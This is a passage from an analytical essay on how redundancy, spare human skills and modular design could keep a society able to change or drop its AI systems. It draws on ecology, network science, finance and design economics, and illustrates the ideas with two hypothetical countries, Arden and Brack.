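Brack could do well on all these measures. Its rulers could ban any discussion of elections and still maintain the world's best seed bank, export goods that are close to many complex products, and encourage engineers to invent freely. Some of this variety might survive the regime and help a later society, but it would not let people in Brack choose that society.

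Economic growth is a particularly poor test for a measure of political options. In the *Atlas*'s analysis of growth from 1996 to 2008, removing the two complexity measures reduced the explained variation by 18.3 percentage points. Removing the World Bank's measure of "voice and accountability", which reflects how much say citizens have, reduced it by only 0.8 points. An index can therefore predict growth well without reflecting the main difference between Arden and Brack.

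PD has a different problem in politics. It works as well as it does in biology because species mostly inherit their features along separate branches. Countries copy laws from one another, so the time since two of them separated is a poor guide to how different their institutions are. Weitzman's function doesn't need a tree, but its result depends on which differences people think matter. A monarchist and a socialist, for example, would judge the distances between the same three constitutions differently.

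Variety in ideas is more relevant, because voters can't demand a policy that nobody has proposed. But most of the experiments concern metaphors, slogans and essays, and people who write similar metaphors may still disagree about justice. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) comes closer to moral questions. It compares how models and people from different cultures rate the expression of emotions. The average correlation was 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people. If people relied on these models for advice about how to behave, some cultural differences might fade, although the study did not test this.

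Optionality depends on how different the options are and whether people can reach them. None of these measures captures both, since PD covers only the first and the outlook index only the second. Researchers could test both in Arden, where the AI law lapses every twenty years. Before a renewal, they could collect proposals for the next law from people working with and without AI, and have judges who don't know which proposals involved AI sort them into distinct policies. They could then record which policies reached a vote. Comparing the number of distinct policies from each group would show whether AI had narrowed the ideas, and the votes would show how many of those ideas Arden's political process made available.

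## Redundancy and spare capacity

Arden can stop using AI in its hospitals only if enough staff can work without it, but the hospitals have little use for such staff while the AI is running. Keeping them anyway is a form of redundancy. Some redundancy only keeps a system running as it is, while some also makes the system easier to change.

### Copies, reserves and overlapping parts

It helps to separate three things that people call redundancy:

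- Identical spares are extra copies of the same component. The heart has many pacemaker cells that generate the same beat, and a haulage firm may keep an extra lorry of the model it already uses.
- Reserves are stocks that a system can draw on for a while. A hibernating bear lives on its fat, and a factory can run on stored parts while its supplier is closed.
- Degeneracy is partial overlap between structurally different components. Cells can break down glucose through two chemical pathways that can replace each other but have different overall effects. Similarly, lorries and trains can both take grain to a port, but only lorries can collect it from a farm.

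Identical spares can all fail at once, as two copies of a house key do when the lock is changed. A reserve helps with many kinds of trouble until it runs out. Degenerate components, which differ in structure but can do the same job, are less likely to fail together, though the substitute may work less well. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) gives pacemaker cells and glucose pathways as examples.

Overlapping abilities can also let a spare person in one role make up for a shortage in another, even if that person can't do the missing job. Suppose an ambulance station has one nurse too many, and its only call handler falls ill. If everyone has a single skill, the extra nurse can't help. But if one driver can also take calls and another nurse can also drive, the driver can take the calls, that nurse can drive, and the extra nurse can do that nurse's job.

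In an earlier paper also titled *Degeneracy*, Whitacre and Bender (2009) tested this idea in a computer model with 16 genes and 8 traits. Each gene could contribute to at most two traits and shift its contribution between them. In one version the genes came in groups of identical copies, while in the other the traits they could support overlapped only partly. Both versions started with the same total capacity and four genes able to support each trait.

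The program deleted genes, let the remaining ones redistribute their activity, and checked whether the system still performed within 5% of its original level. The version with partial overlap could stay within that limit with about 660 different sets of surviving genes, compared with 280 for the version with identical copies. One further deletion could produce about 1,900 distinct new combinations of traits in the overlapping version, but only about 90 in the other.

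Losing one identical copy has the same effect whichever copy it is. When abilities overlap only partly, each series of losses leaves a different arrangement, so the next loss can have a different result. Adding genes made both versions harder to damage, but it hardly increased the number of new forms in the version with identical copies.

All of this evidence is simulated. Mutations in the model could only delete genes, so every new form fell short of what the existing environment required. Whitacre and Bender did not test whether any of these forms would have been useful in another environment. The model therefore supports the claim that degeneracy produces more variety than copying does, but not yet that the variety is valuable.

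### Measuring alternative routes

The ecologist Robert Ulanowicz developed a measure of redundancy for networks in which something flows, such as food, money or electricity. Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying sustainability*, split a network's total capacity, C, into an organized part, called ascendency (A), and a reserve of alternative routes. C and A are the quantities that zu Castell and Schrenk called potential and connectedness, but T(i→j) can now be a flow of goods or energy as well as information. T is again the total flow, and out(i) and in(j) are the totals leaving i and reaching j:

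C = −Σ T(i→j) · log [ T(i→j) / T ]

A = Σ T(i→j) · log [ T(i→j) · T / (out(i) · in(j)) ]

Reserve = C − A

a = A / C

The ratio a runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each flow has few alternative routes. Here are three ways in which two suppliers could send 100 units to two buyers, with logarithms to base 2:

| Supplier 1 to buyer 1 | Supplier 1 to buyer 2 | Supplier 2 to buyer 1 | Supplier 2 to buyer 2 | C | A | Reserve | a |
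|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 147 | 53 | 94 | 0.36 |

In the first row, you can work out who bought a unit from who sold it, but in the second, the seller gives no information about the buyer. In the third, each buyer has a main supplier and a small account with the other.

The formulas use only flows that are already happening, so the reserve they measure excludes ordinary spare capacity, such as an unused generator or an emergency contract. If supplier 1 closes, 50 units disappear in all three cases, and alternative routes help only if supplier 2 can produce more. If supplier 2 has an idle factory and can deliver to both buyers at short notice, neither buyer need go short, even in the first case, where the measure shows no reserve. Leaving out unused capacity is a serious gap in a proxy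 for optionality, which depends partly on routes that nobody is using yet.

### Is there a best balance?

Ecologists first expected ascendency to keep rising as an ecosystem matured, much as connectedness rises in the conservation phase of the adaptive cycle. According to *Benchmarking Successional Progress in a Quantitative Food Web*, later work suggested that lasting ecosystems settle at an intermediate level. An ecosystem with too little organization can behave chaotically, and one without enough alternative routes is exposed to shocks.

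A common way to score the balance is

Robustness = −a · ln(a)

which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and highest when a is 1/e, or about 0.37. The 45/5/5/45 network is therefore close to the proposed optimum. So are real food webs. Panyam and Layton (2019), in *A quantitative engineering study of ecosystem robustness using thermodynamic power cycles*, reported an average a of 0.414 for 38 of them.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the optimum follows from the formula. If robustness were A multiplied by the reserve, as another researcher had proposed, the best value of a would be 0.5. Ulanowicz and colleagues conceded that nothing requires the peak to be at 1/e, and added an adjustable exponent b:

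Robustness = −e · aᵇ · ln(aᵇ)

The peak is now at e^(−1/b), so changing b can move it anywhere between 0 and 1. They chose b = 1.288 to put the peak at 0.46, the middle of the range in which measured food webs fell. This assumes that surviving ecosystems cluster around the best value, which is the point in question. They also set one edge of the range arbitrarily.

Even the food webs' position is uncertain. Ulanowicz and colleagues note that food webs with more detailed data tend to have lower values of a, so the result depends partly on how finely a researcher divides an ecosystem. The original robustness formula is also flat near its peak. Any network whose a is between 0.25 and 0.5 scores within 6% of the maximum, so small differences in score mean little.

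Wei and Zhou (2026) proved in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks* that flows among three or more components can always be arranged so that *a* is exactly 1/e, the proposed optimum. A one-way ring has an *a* of 1, while a network with equal flows between all its components has an *a* below 1/e, so if one is gradually blended into the other, *a* must equal 1/e at some point. With only two components, *a* is always 1. The proof does not show that 1/e is the best value.

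Researchers have nevertheless applied the optimum to economies. Goerner, Lietaer and Ulanowicz (2009) extended the measure to economic sustainability, and *Quantifying the dynamic structural resilience of international staple food trade networks* (2025) uses 1/e as the ideal for trade in food. *Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks* (2013) covers six networks, including trade in oil and in iron and steel. It compares them with ecosystems and concludes that they could become more efficient without losing robustness. If that is wrong, people who act on it would remove routes they need.

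### Why competition removes slack

Suppose a backup warehouse costs a company $1 million a year and would save it $30 million in a disruption that happens once in 20 years on average. The warehouse saves an average of $1.5 million a year, so it is worth having. But a rival without one can charge lower prices, and has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting through the next five years without a disruption. By then the company with the warehouse may have lost its customers. Some of the warehouse's benefit also goes to people who don't pay for it, such as customers of other firms that would otherwise run short.

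Ulanowicz and colleagues give an example from the cypress wetlands of Florida, where carbon passes from prawns to alligators through turtles, snakes and large fish. The fish are the most efficient route. If they displaced the other two, the total flow would rise from 102.6 to 121.8 milligrams of carbon per square metre a year, but the reserve would fall to zero. A virus that killed the fish would then cut the alligators off from the prawns. If the turtles and snakes were still there, the total might fall only to 99.7. The calculations are deliberately extreme, and the last one assumes that turtles and snakes could take over much of the flow from the fish.

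The closest measured case in supply chains comes from *Network structure impacts global commodity trade growth and resilience* (Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and Fath, 2017), which studied trade between countries in 97 classes of goods from 1996 to 2012. It defines "efficiency" as A divided by total flow and "redundancy" as the reserve divided by total flow. More efficient networks grew faster over the whole period (correlation 0.28), which fits the idea that concentrated trade helps growth. The paper measured resilience as a network's average growth in 2010–12, after the global recession, minus its average growth in 2006–08. Growth tended to hold up worse in networks that had been more efficient before the recession (correlation −0.36).

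Redundancy by itself did not predict the change in growth across all the networks. It was linked to smaller losses (correlation 0.40) only among the 49 networks whose growth had fallen, a group defined by the outcome that Kharrazi and colleagues were trying to explain. Efficient networks also tended to grow faster, so they may have had more growth to lose.

The result also counts against using 1/e as a target. Commodity networks were generally more redundant than this value, so the formula implies that the more efficient ones should have been more robust, but they lost more growth. Kharrazi and colleagues warn that the best value for an economy may differ from the theoretical one, and that the measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of shock. *Comprehensive Resilience Assessment of Global Staple Food Trade Networks* makes the related point that a network's fixed features can't fully capture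 how it responds under stress.

A system can sometimes become more efficient without losing slack, however. Panyam and Layton calculated a for 23 designs of the energy cycles used in power plants and jet engines, and got values from 0.56 to 0.82, all well above the food-web average. Changes that saved fuel usually came with a higher a. But adding two components to a basic steam cycle, one to reheat the steam and one to warm the water, raised its thermal efficiency from 43% to 47% and lowered a from 0.82 to 0.60. The new design also had more routes for energy to flow through.

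### People as a fallback for AI

A second copy of an AI system in another data centre is an identical spare, so it will probably repeat the first copy's mistakes. People who can do the same work are a degenerate backup. They may be slower, but they fail for different reasons and can also do other things, such as question a rule that makes no sense. This backup matters even if AI never turns against anyone because, as Chin and colleagues point out, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

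A skill kept as spare capacity can fade when nobody uses it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for an early form of this effect. In their first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these, while those who had never had it solved 74%. They also skipped more, 20% against 11%.

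Part of that gap probably came from how the team selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, the team fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank, with scores of 71% and 77%, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%.

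How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions, so the experiments probably measured missed practice and reduced effort more than lost skill. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts.

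Evidence from working professionals is more relevant but harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which raises the concern that doctors who use AI in bowel examinations become less skilled at working without it. The study observed doctors in several medical centres that had started to use AI, so other changes at the centres could also have affected the doctors' performance. New doctors might also never learn the skill, a separate danger that Ke and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling".

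### What the reserve preserves and what it costs

If 4% of Arden's tax officials who can work without AI leave each year and nobody trains replacements, 44% of them will remain after twenty years (0.96²⁰), when the AI law comes up for renewal. Parliament could still legally remove the AI, but doing so would mean years of late refunds and unpaid pensions. A trained reserve would shorten that transition and make smaller changes possible, such as using AI to check calculations but not to decide who gets audited.

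Keeping a reserve of skilled people requires spending on salaries and training. It can also hurt whoever needs the job done, if AI does the job better and people practise without it. For example, a hospital might read 20,000 scans a year with an AI system that finds five more cancers per 1,000 scans than its doctors do. If the doctors read a tenth of the scans without help, they would miss ten cancers a year that the AI would have found. The hospital could avoid this by having doctors record their own opinion before they see the AI's, but that takes time on every scan they practise on. A private hospital that pays for this time has higher costs than competitors that don't, so a government that wants to keep the skill will probably have to require the practice or pay for it.

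Backups can also make an arrangement harder to leave. In Whitacre and Bender's model, extra identical copies made the system more robust but gave it access to few new forms. Whitacre suggests that robust design also often hinders later change in human systems, such as bureaucracies, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. If Arden installs a second copy of the AI that assesses welfare claims, an outage no longer forces anyone to ask whether the system is good. Other offices can then safely rely on it, and each one that does makes it harder to remove.

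Human reserves can have the same effect. Officials who can run the present tax system by hand preserve the option of using less AI, but they also preserve that system and may resist a reform that makes their training worthless. Broader skills help more, because an official who understands accounting and law could help run several kinds of tax system, including some that parliament hasn't yet considered.

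In Brack, the type of backup affects who has power. A second AI system to direct the police would protect the rulers against a breakdown without making them depend on anyone new. Human officers would also protect them, but the officers could refuse orders, so the rulers would have to keep them loyal. That would restore a little of the bargaining power that MacAskill fears people will lose, but only to the officers, who might use it to protect their own position.

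## Modularity: containing shocks and changing one part at a time

Even with trained reserve staff, Arden can drop an AI system only if removing it doesn't stop everything connected to it. That depends on modularity, the division of a system into loosely linked parts. Modularity might keep futures open by stopping a failure in one part from reaching the others, and by letting people change one part while the rest keeps working.

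### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds the parts one at a time, and if he stops to answer the phone before he has finished, the whole watch falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

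If the chance of an interruption while adding each part is p, the average number of steps needed to finish a group of k parts is

Steps = [(1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1] / p

Tempus has to finish one group of 1,000, while Hora has to finish 111 groups of ten. Simon estimated that with p at 0.01 Hora would be about 4,000 times as fast. The computer scientist J. H. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an MIT course, corrects the figure to 1,973. The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

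| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

When interruptions are very rare, Hora is slightly slower than Tempus because he has to join his groups of parts together as well as build them. A company that has had no disruptions for years may therefore merge its separate systems to save money, just as competition removes spare capacity.

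Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links between its parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run responds only to the overall effect of the others. His example is a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the differences within each room even out in a few hours, while the differences between rooms take days. Weak links therefore give people time to respond to a shock, but a slow pressure can still spread from one part to another.

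Simon thought most economies were nearly decomposable, apart from household spending. Most prices depend strongly on only a few others, but households buy from almost every industry, so a fall in their spending can affect all of them.

### Scoring a network

To use modularity as a proxy, someone has to measure it. Counting the links between groups is not enough, because anyone can reduce that number to zero by putting the whole network in one group. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, the physicist Mark Newman argues that a good division has fewer links between groups than chance would produce. The usual score is

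Q = Σ (share of links inside the module − share expected by chance)

where the sum runs over all modules. The share expected by chance is the square of the module's share of all link ends. Suppose two equal modules keep 90% of links internal. Each contains 45% of the links and would contain 25% by chance (0.5²), so Q is 0.20 + 0.20, or 0.4. According to *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, which introduced the score, networks with strong modules typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

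Scores from different networks are hard to compare. Ten equal modules that also keep 90% of their links internal have a score of 0.8, although the same share of links crosses between modules. *Resolution limit in community detection* adds that a score means little unless compared with scores for random networks of the same size, because those can be high by chance. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) points out that very different divisions of one network can also have nearly identical scores.

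Choosing the division with the highest score can even hide obvious modules. One example is a network of 30 groups of five friends, where everyone knows everyone else in their group and a single friendship connects each group to the next in a ring. Treating the groups as 30 modules gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888. A researcher who looks for the highest score would therefore report 15 modules instead of 30.

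The modularity score sometimes predicts where a system will break. Newman tested his method on friendships in an American karate club that later split in a dispute, and the two modules matched the two sides exactly. The result is impressive, but it comes from one well-known club, and knowing where a group may split is different from knowing whether a shock will stay on one side.

*Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems* (Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha, 2015) takes a more direct approach, defining modules as groups within which a disturbance spreads fast and between which it spreads slowly. This definition is closer to what a planner needs, but using it requires a record or model of the system's behaviour as well as a map of its links.

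### Does modularity contain shocks?

The clearest experimental evidence comes from springtails, tiny animals that live in soil. In *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations*, Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) connected springtail populations into networks and then disturbed one population. In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within that population's module.

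The team also built a computer model of the experiment. In it, as with the watchmakers, modularity was a disadvantage only when there were no disturbances. Without them, more modular networks supported fewer animals in total, but even with a small local disturbance, the benefit of protecting the other populations outweighed that loss.

Whether links do harm depends on what moves along them. Animals from an undamaged area can repopulate a damaged one, but disease can spread back along the same route. *Disturbance type determines how connectivity shapes ecosystem resilience* describes an experiment with algae-eating hermit crabs that combined three levels of connection with several kinds of disturbance. As the title indicates, the effect of connection depended on the disturbance. Similarly, a country that closes its borders to keep out an epidemic may also keep out nurses and medicine.

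Results for whole food webs are more mixed. Stouffer and Bascompte (2011), in *Compartmentalization increases food-web persistence*, found that modules slowed the spread of extinctions and helped more species survive in the long run, especially in complex food webs. But Mougi (2018), in *Spatial compartmentation and food web stability*, modelled food webs spread over several habitats and found that strong separation made large systems less stable and that moderate migration between habitats helped.

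Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, worked out mathematically when dividing a community into two modules helps it recover from small disturbances. They kept the total number of links the same and moved more of them inside the modules. This moderately improved stability if the modules were about equal in size and the species harmed one another on average. In other conditions, modularity made no difference or made the community less stable. Arranging the links as in a food web almost eliminated the benefit.

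May's criterion helps explain why, because it depends on the number of species multiplied by the share of pairs that interact. With 1,000 species and a fifth of pairs interacting, that product is 200. If helpful and harmful effects balance out, the effect of a complete split depends on the modules' sizes:

- Two separate modules of 500 have 40% of pairs interacting in each, because each module now contains half the links. The product is still 200, so nothing has improved.
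- Separate modules of 700 and 300 have about 34.5% of pairs interacting in each. The product for the larger module is 241, so it is less stable than the original community.

The calculation shows a risk that policymakers could overlook when separating trade blocs. If two blocs of countries cut their trade with each other and replace every lost link with one inside their own bloc, each bloc becomes more tightly connected. A crisis is then less likely to spread from one bloc to the other, but the larger bloc may handle its own crises worse.

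These studies also measure different things. Stouffer and Bascompte looked at which species survive, while Grilli and colleagues looked at whether a community returns to its previous balance after a small disturbance. A modular community could lose that balance in one place and still keep most of its species.

### Banks and the size of the shock

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May, the ecologist behind the stability criterion, also applied the idea to finance. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), they argued that a modular banking system can stop one bank's failure from spreading to all the others. They related this to the debate about limiting the size of banks or separating their activities.

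Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that the most stable structure depends on the size of the loss. A densely connected network spreads small losses so thinly that banks can absorb them. Once losses pass a certain size, the same connections spread failure, and banks do better in groups that are only weakly connected to each other.

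A simplified example shows the reversal. Suppose each of 20 banks can absorb a loss of 5, and connected banks share any loss equally:

| Total loss | All 20 banks share it | Four separate groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 each, and none fail | 12 each in one group, and five fail |
| 200 | 10 each, and all 20 fail | 40 each in one group, and five fail |

The groups lose five banks in either case, while the connected system loses either none of its banks or all of them. Someone worried mainly about ordinary losses would connect the banks, while someone worried about the collapse of the whole system would separate them. A regulator who doesn't know how large the next shock will be can't identify the best structure from the network alone.

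The groups are also separate only if their banks hold different assets. Haldane and May describe how a failing bank may sell its assets cheaply, which lowers their market price and weakens any other bank that holds them. Two banks that have never lent to each other can therefore fail together.

### Why living things have modules

If modularity only sometimes protects a system, we need another explanation for why it is common in nature. It may be common because it makes change easier. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used a computer to evolve electronic circuits with four inputs. One goal required a circuit to respond if the first two inputs differed from each other and the last two did too. Another required it to respond if either pair differed.

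In Kashtan and Alon's simulations, circuits that evolved towards a single goal were usually not modular. When the goal switched between two alternatives every 20 generations, the circuits developed separate modules for comparing each pair of inputs, and could adapt to a switch within a few generations by changing how they combined the results. The modules appeared because the two goals shared these smaller tasks. Switching between goals with nothing in common did not produce modules.

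Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules can evolve even if the goal never changes. They evolved simple artificial neural networks, selecting some for both performance and fewer or shorter connections. These networks became more modular than those selected for performance alone, and later adapted faster to new tasks. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, a review by De Domenico (2025), likewise argues that the energy needed to build and maintain connections favours sparse, modular networks. Their greater evolvability could then be a by-product, as it was at first in the bacteria that evolved the ability to switch their cellulose on and off.

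Modules can also form without any selection for them. Gilarranz (2020), in *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks*, found that patchy habitats and animals' movement between patches are enough to produce modular networks. *Origin of compartmentalization in food webs* explains the modules in real food webs by the niches that species occupy. So finding modules in a long-lived system doesn't show that they helped it last. For example, provinces on either side of a mountain range may form separate modules because the road between them is bad.

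### What separate parts are worth

In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark made a mathematical case for changing one part at a time and credited modular design with much of the computer industry's rapid innovation. They modeled a redesign as an option, because people can adopt it if it turns out better and otherwise keep what they have.

Suppose the value of redesigning a whole system varies around zero on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About half of the redesigns would make the system worse, but nobody has to adopt those, so they count as zero. The average gain is then

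1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4

Now divide the system into nine independent modules that contribute equally to the variation. Variances add up, so each module has a standard deviation of 1/√9, or a third. One redesign of each module is worth a third of 0.4 on average, and the nine together are worth about 1.2. In general,

Value = 0.4 × √(number of modules)

Modularity is valuable because it lets people keep the good parts of a redesign and reject the bad ones, rather than having to accept or reject all of it as they would with a single system.

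Developing several designs in parallel and keeping the best also adds value. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (2002), a working paper by Clark and Baldwin, extends the calculation to this case. With two attempts at each redesign, 0.4 rises to 0.68, so nine modules are worth about 2.

However, somebody has to pay for testing each new module and fitting it to the others. The table subtracts this cost, measured in the same units as the gains:

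| Modules | Value before costs | After a cost of 0.1 per module | After a cost of 0.05 per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 1.99 | −0.51 | 0.74 |

At a cost of 0.1, four modules are best, and nine are no better than one. Halving the cost raises the best number to 16. So if AI makes redesigns much cheaper to write and test, dividing a system more finely could become worthwhile. Clark and Baldwin also subtract the cost of creating the modular design. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002), they add that a module's value depends on its "visibility", which reflects how many other modules have to change when it does.

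The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, extend the model to allow for correlation and for waiting before splitting a project. In the simple version above, if the results of any two module redesigns have a correlation r, the gain becomes

Value = 0.4 × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)r)]

The quantity under the square root is the same effective number that measures how much insurance a group of suppliers provides. With nine modules and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 2.6, and the value before costs falls from 1.2 to 0.65. Such a correlation could arise if all nine redesigns relied on the same mistaken theory or the same AI model.

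### Where the model fails for societies

Baldwin and Clark's model is the most direct formal link between a structural property, modularity, and the value of having options. It also lets us count the options. An undivided system with an old and a new design has two possible forms, while a system of nine modules with two versions each has 512 (2⁹). But the model works only if people can test designs without having to adopt them and can tell afterwards which is better.

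Software comes close to meeting these conditions, because engineers can run a new program on a test machine and delete it if it fails. A new pension system is further from meeting them. Its effects may take forty years to appear, and by then people will have planned their lives around it. Voters may also disagree about whether it is better, since a reform can help poor pensioners and hurt rich ones. And the government can't test it fully without putting people's pensions at risk.

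Some functions are hard to separate. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2005) observes that designers of low-power electronics can choose their modules fairly freely, while designers of machines that need a lot of power have much less choice. Laws can also be hard to separate. A new income tax, for example, changes how many people work, which changes the cost of unemployment benefits and the demand for childcare. A change that helps one ministry can therefore easily make things worse for another.

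Dividing such a system too finely can prevent it from improving. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, a 2004 simulation study, found that too much integration slows adaptation and can make an organisation settle too early on an inferior design. Too much modularity can cause endless cycling, in which the parts keep changing but performance doesn't improve. The parts are like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction, each reacting sensibly to the other's last move but unable to solve the problem alone.

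The rules that connect the modules also limit optionality. Hospitals in Arden might change AI suppliers easily because all suppliers use the same format for medical records. But the format becomes harder to replace as more hospitals and suppliers rely on it. Modularity therefore makes some futures easier to reach by fixing the rules that all of them share. The 512 combinations may include many arrangements of hospitals and suppliers but no other way of organising health care.

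The model also doesn't specify who holds the options. Brack's rulers could divide the state into nine replaceable modules and keep whichever version of each gave them more control. This would make the rulers' options more valuable, but everyone else would still have none.

### A shared layer under separate parts

Organisations that look separate may depend on the same thing. Most websites use PHP, a programming language, and many of their owners have nothing to do with one another. If word of a critical flaw in PHP leaked before most sites could install a fix, many of them would be vulnerable at the same time.

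If a newspaper and a hospital both use PHP for their websites, a security flaw in PHP could expose them to the same attack on the same day, even though a map of which organisations deal with one another would probably put them in different modules. Either could limit access to its site until it had installed the fix, but that would turn away readers or patients.

A single fix to the shared layer could also protect every site that installed it. If each site used its own language, one flaw would affect fewer sites, but far fewer people would check each language for flaws.

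General-purpose AI models could create a shared layer under sectors that used to be more independent. A hospital, a bank and a tax office employ different people and use different equipment, so a mistake in one seldom appears in the others. If all three use the same model to read documents, a flaw in how it reads dates could affect medical records, loans and tax bills in the same week. Using models from different companies may not fully prevent this, because their errors are correlated.

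Most of this change can fail to show up in the modularity score. For example, two sectors of 20 organisations each, with 45 links inside each sector and 10 between them, have a Q of 0.4. If all 40 organisations then connect to one AI supplier, and the supplier counts as part of either sector, Q falls only to about 0.28, close to the usual range for modular networks. But a failure at the supplier can now reach every organisation in one step.

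A better check would map what each organisation depends on as well as whom it deals with, and then test the map. Arden could disconnect one AI supplier for a day and record which services stop. The results would show dependencies that nobody had written down, including suppliers' secret or unknowing use of another company's model. They would not reveal flaws that make a system give wrong answers without stopping it, so Arden would also need to compare the systems' mistakes.

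### When every part faces the same threat

Separating parts protects them from one another's failures, but it may make them less able to deal with a threat they all face. Suppose ten provinces face the same new cyberattack, and each has an independent 30% chance of recognising it in time. If they share warnings, there is a 97% chance that at least one will alert the rest (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If they don't, an average of seven will be unprepared.

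Some threats require every province to act. Suppose a single laboratory with poor safeguards could release a dangerous virus. If each of ten provinces independently has a 90% chance of enforcing the necessary rules, there is a 35% chance that all of them will do so (0.9¹⁰). Borders between provinces may not stop the virus once it escapes. A common rule with common inspectors could therefore be safer than ten separate systems, even though a mistake in the rule would affect everyone.

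Loose connections may offer a compromise. In *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, Hein and Bongard (2026) simulated 100 small machines with different bodies and trained each to move forward on flat ground. They joined the machines in pairs with weak or strong connectors, and trained the connectors to keep each pair moving. Then they tested the machines in 12 new environments, including ice, wind, steps and low gravity, without further training.

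Single machines lost the most, with their average distance falling from almost four body lengths to just over two. Pairs of different machines with weak connectors lost the least, while strongly connected pairs did poorly. After training, the connectors helped the worse-performing machine in a pair more than they disturbed the better one. This is a fairer test than many because none of the machines had been in the new environments before, but it measures only how far simple machines can move. The researchers also chose the goal the connectors were trained for, whereas people in a society have to agree on one.

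That difference matters in Brack, where internal permits keep a revolt within one province while the rulers can communicate with all of them. People there might be free to reorganise a village school, but they can't join with people elsewhere to replace the government. Arden's provinces could have just as few everyday links and get the same modularity score, but its voters can still form a national party and change the rules that connect the provinces.

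## Variation, copying and selection among institutions

When provinces can change their own rules, a country can try several arrangements at once, but it benefits only if people find out which ones worked and copy them. Living populations improve in a similar way without anyone planning it, so a system of government might count as evolvable if it keeps producing new rules, passes on the useful ones and drops the rest. Institutional evolvability would match optionality more closely than diversity or modularity does, because it concerns arrangements that nobody has invented yet.

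### From genes to rules

In this comparison, new laws and working methods are the variation. Governments inherit rules through written law and trained officials, and they also imitate one another. In the theoretical paper *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) describes these processes as inheritance across generations and between organizations. Imitation can be very fast. A city can copy another city's bus lanes within a year, whereas a lineage without a genetic switch in the bacterial experiment had to evolve its own.

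Several processes then do the selecting, and each can favour something other than good government:

| Process | Why good rules might spread | What might spread instead |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters keep governments whose rules work | Rules whose benefits appear before the vote and whose costs appear later |
| Migration | People move to well-run places | Low taxes for wealthy people, who can move most easily |
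| Competition between states | Others copy the states that prosper | Rules that pay for large armies |
| Collapse | Bad rules disappear with the governments that made them | Rules that keep a bad government in power |

Harré tracks selection with the Price equation, a standard tool of evolutionary biology. If copying a rule doesn't change its effects, the equation reduces to

Change in average welfare = covariance of spread and welfare / average spread

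A rule's spread is the number of places that use it later divided by the number that use it now. Suppose five provinces use rule A and have a welfare score of 8, while five use rule B and score 5, so the average is 6.5. If two provinces switch from B to A, the spread is 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The covariance between spread and welfare is then 0.6, and average welfare rises by that amount to 7.1. But if rule B lets provinces fund bigger armies, and they conquer two A provinces and impose B on them, the covariance is −0.6 and the average falls to 5.9. Selection is equally strong in both cases, but in the second it favors the rule that gives provinces more military power, even though that rule gives them lower welfare.

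Copying a rule can also fail to reproduce its benefit. If rule A gives a score of only 5 in the two provinces that adopt it, the average stays at 6.5.

### Many centres of decision

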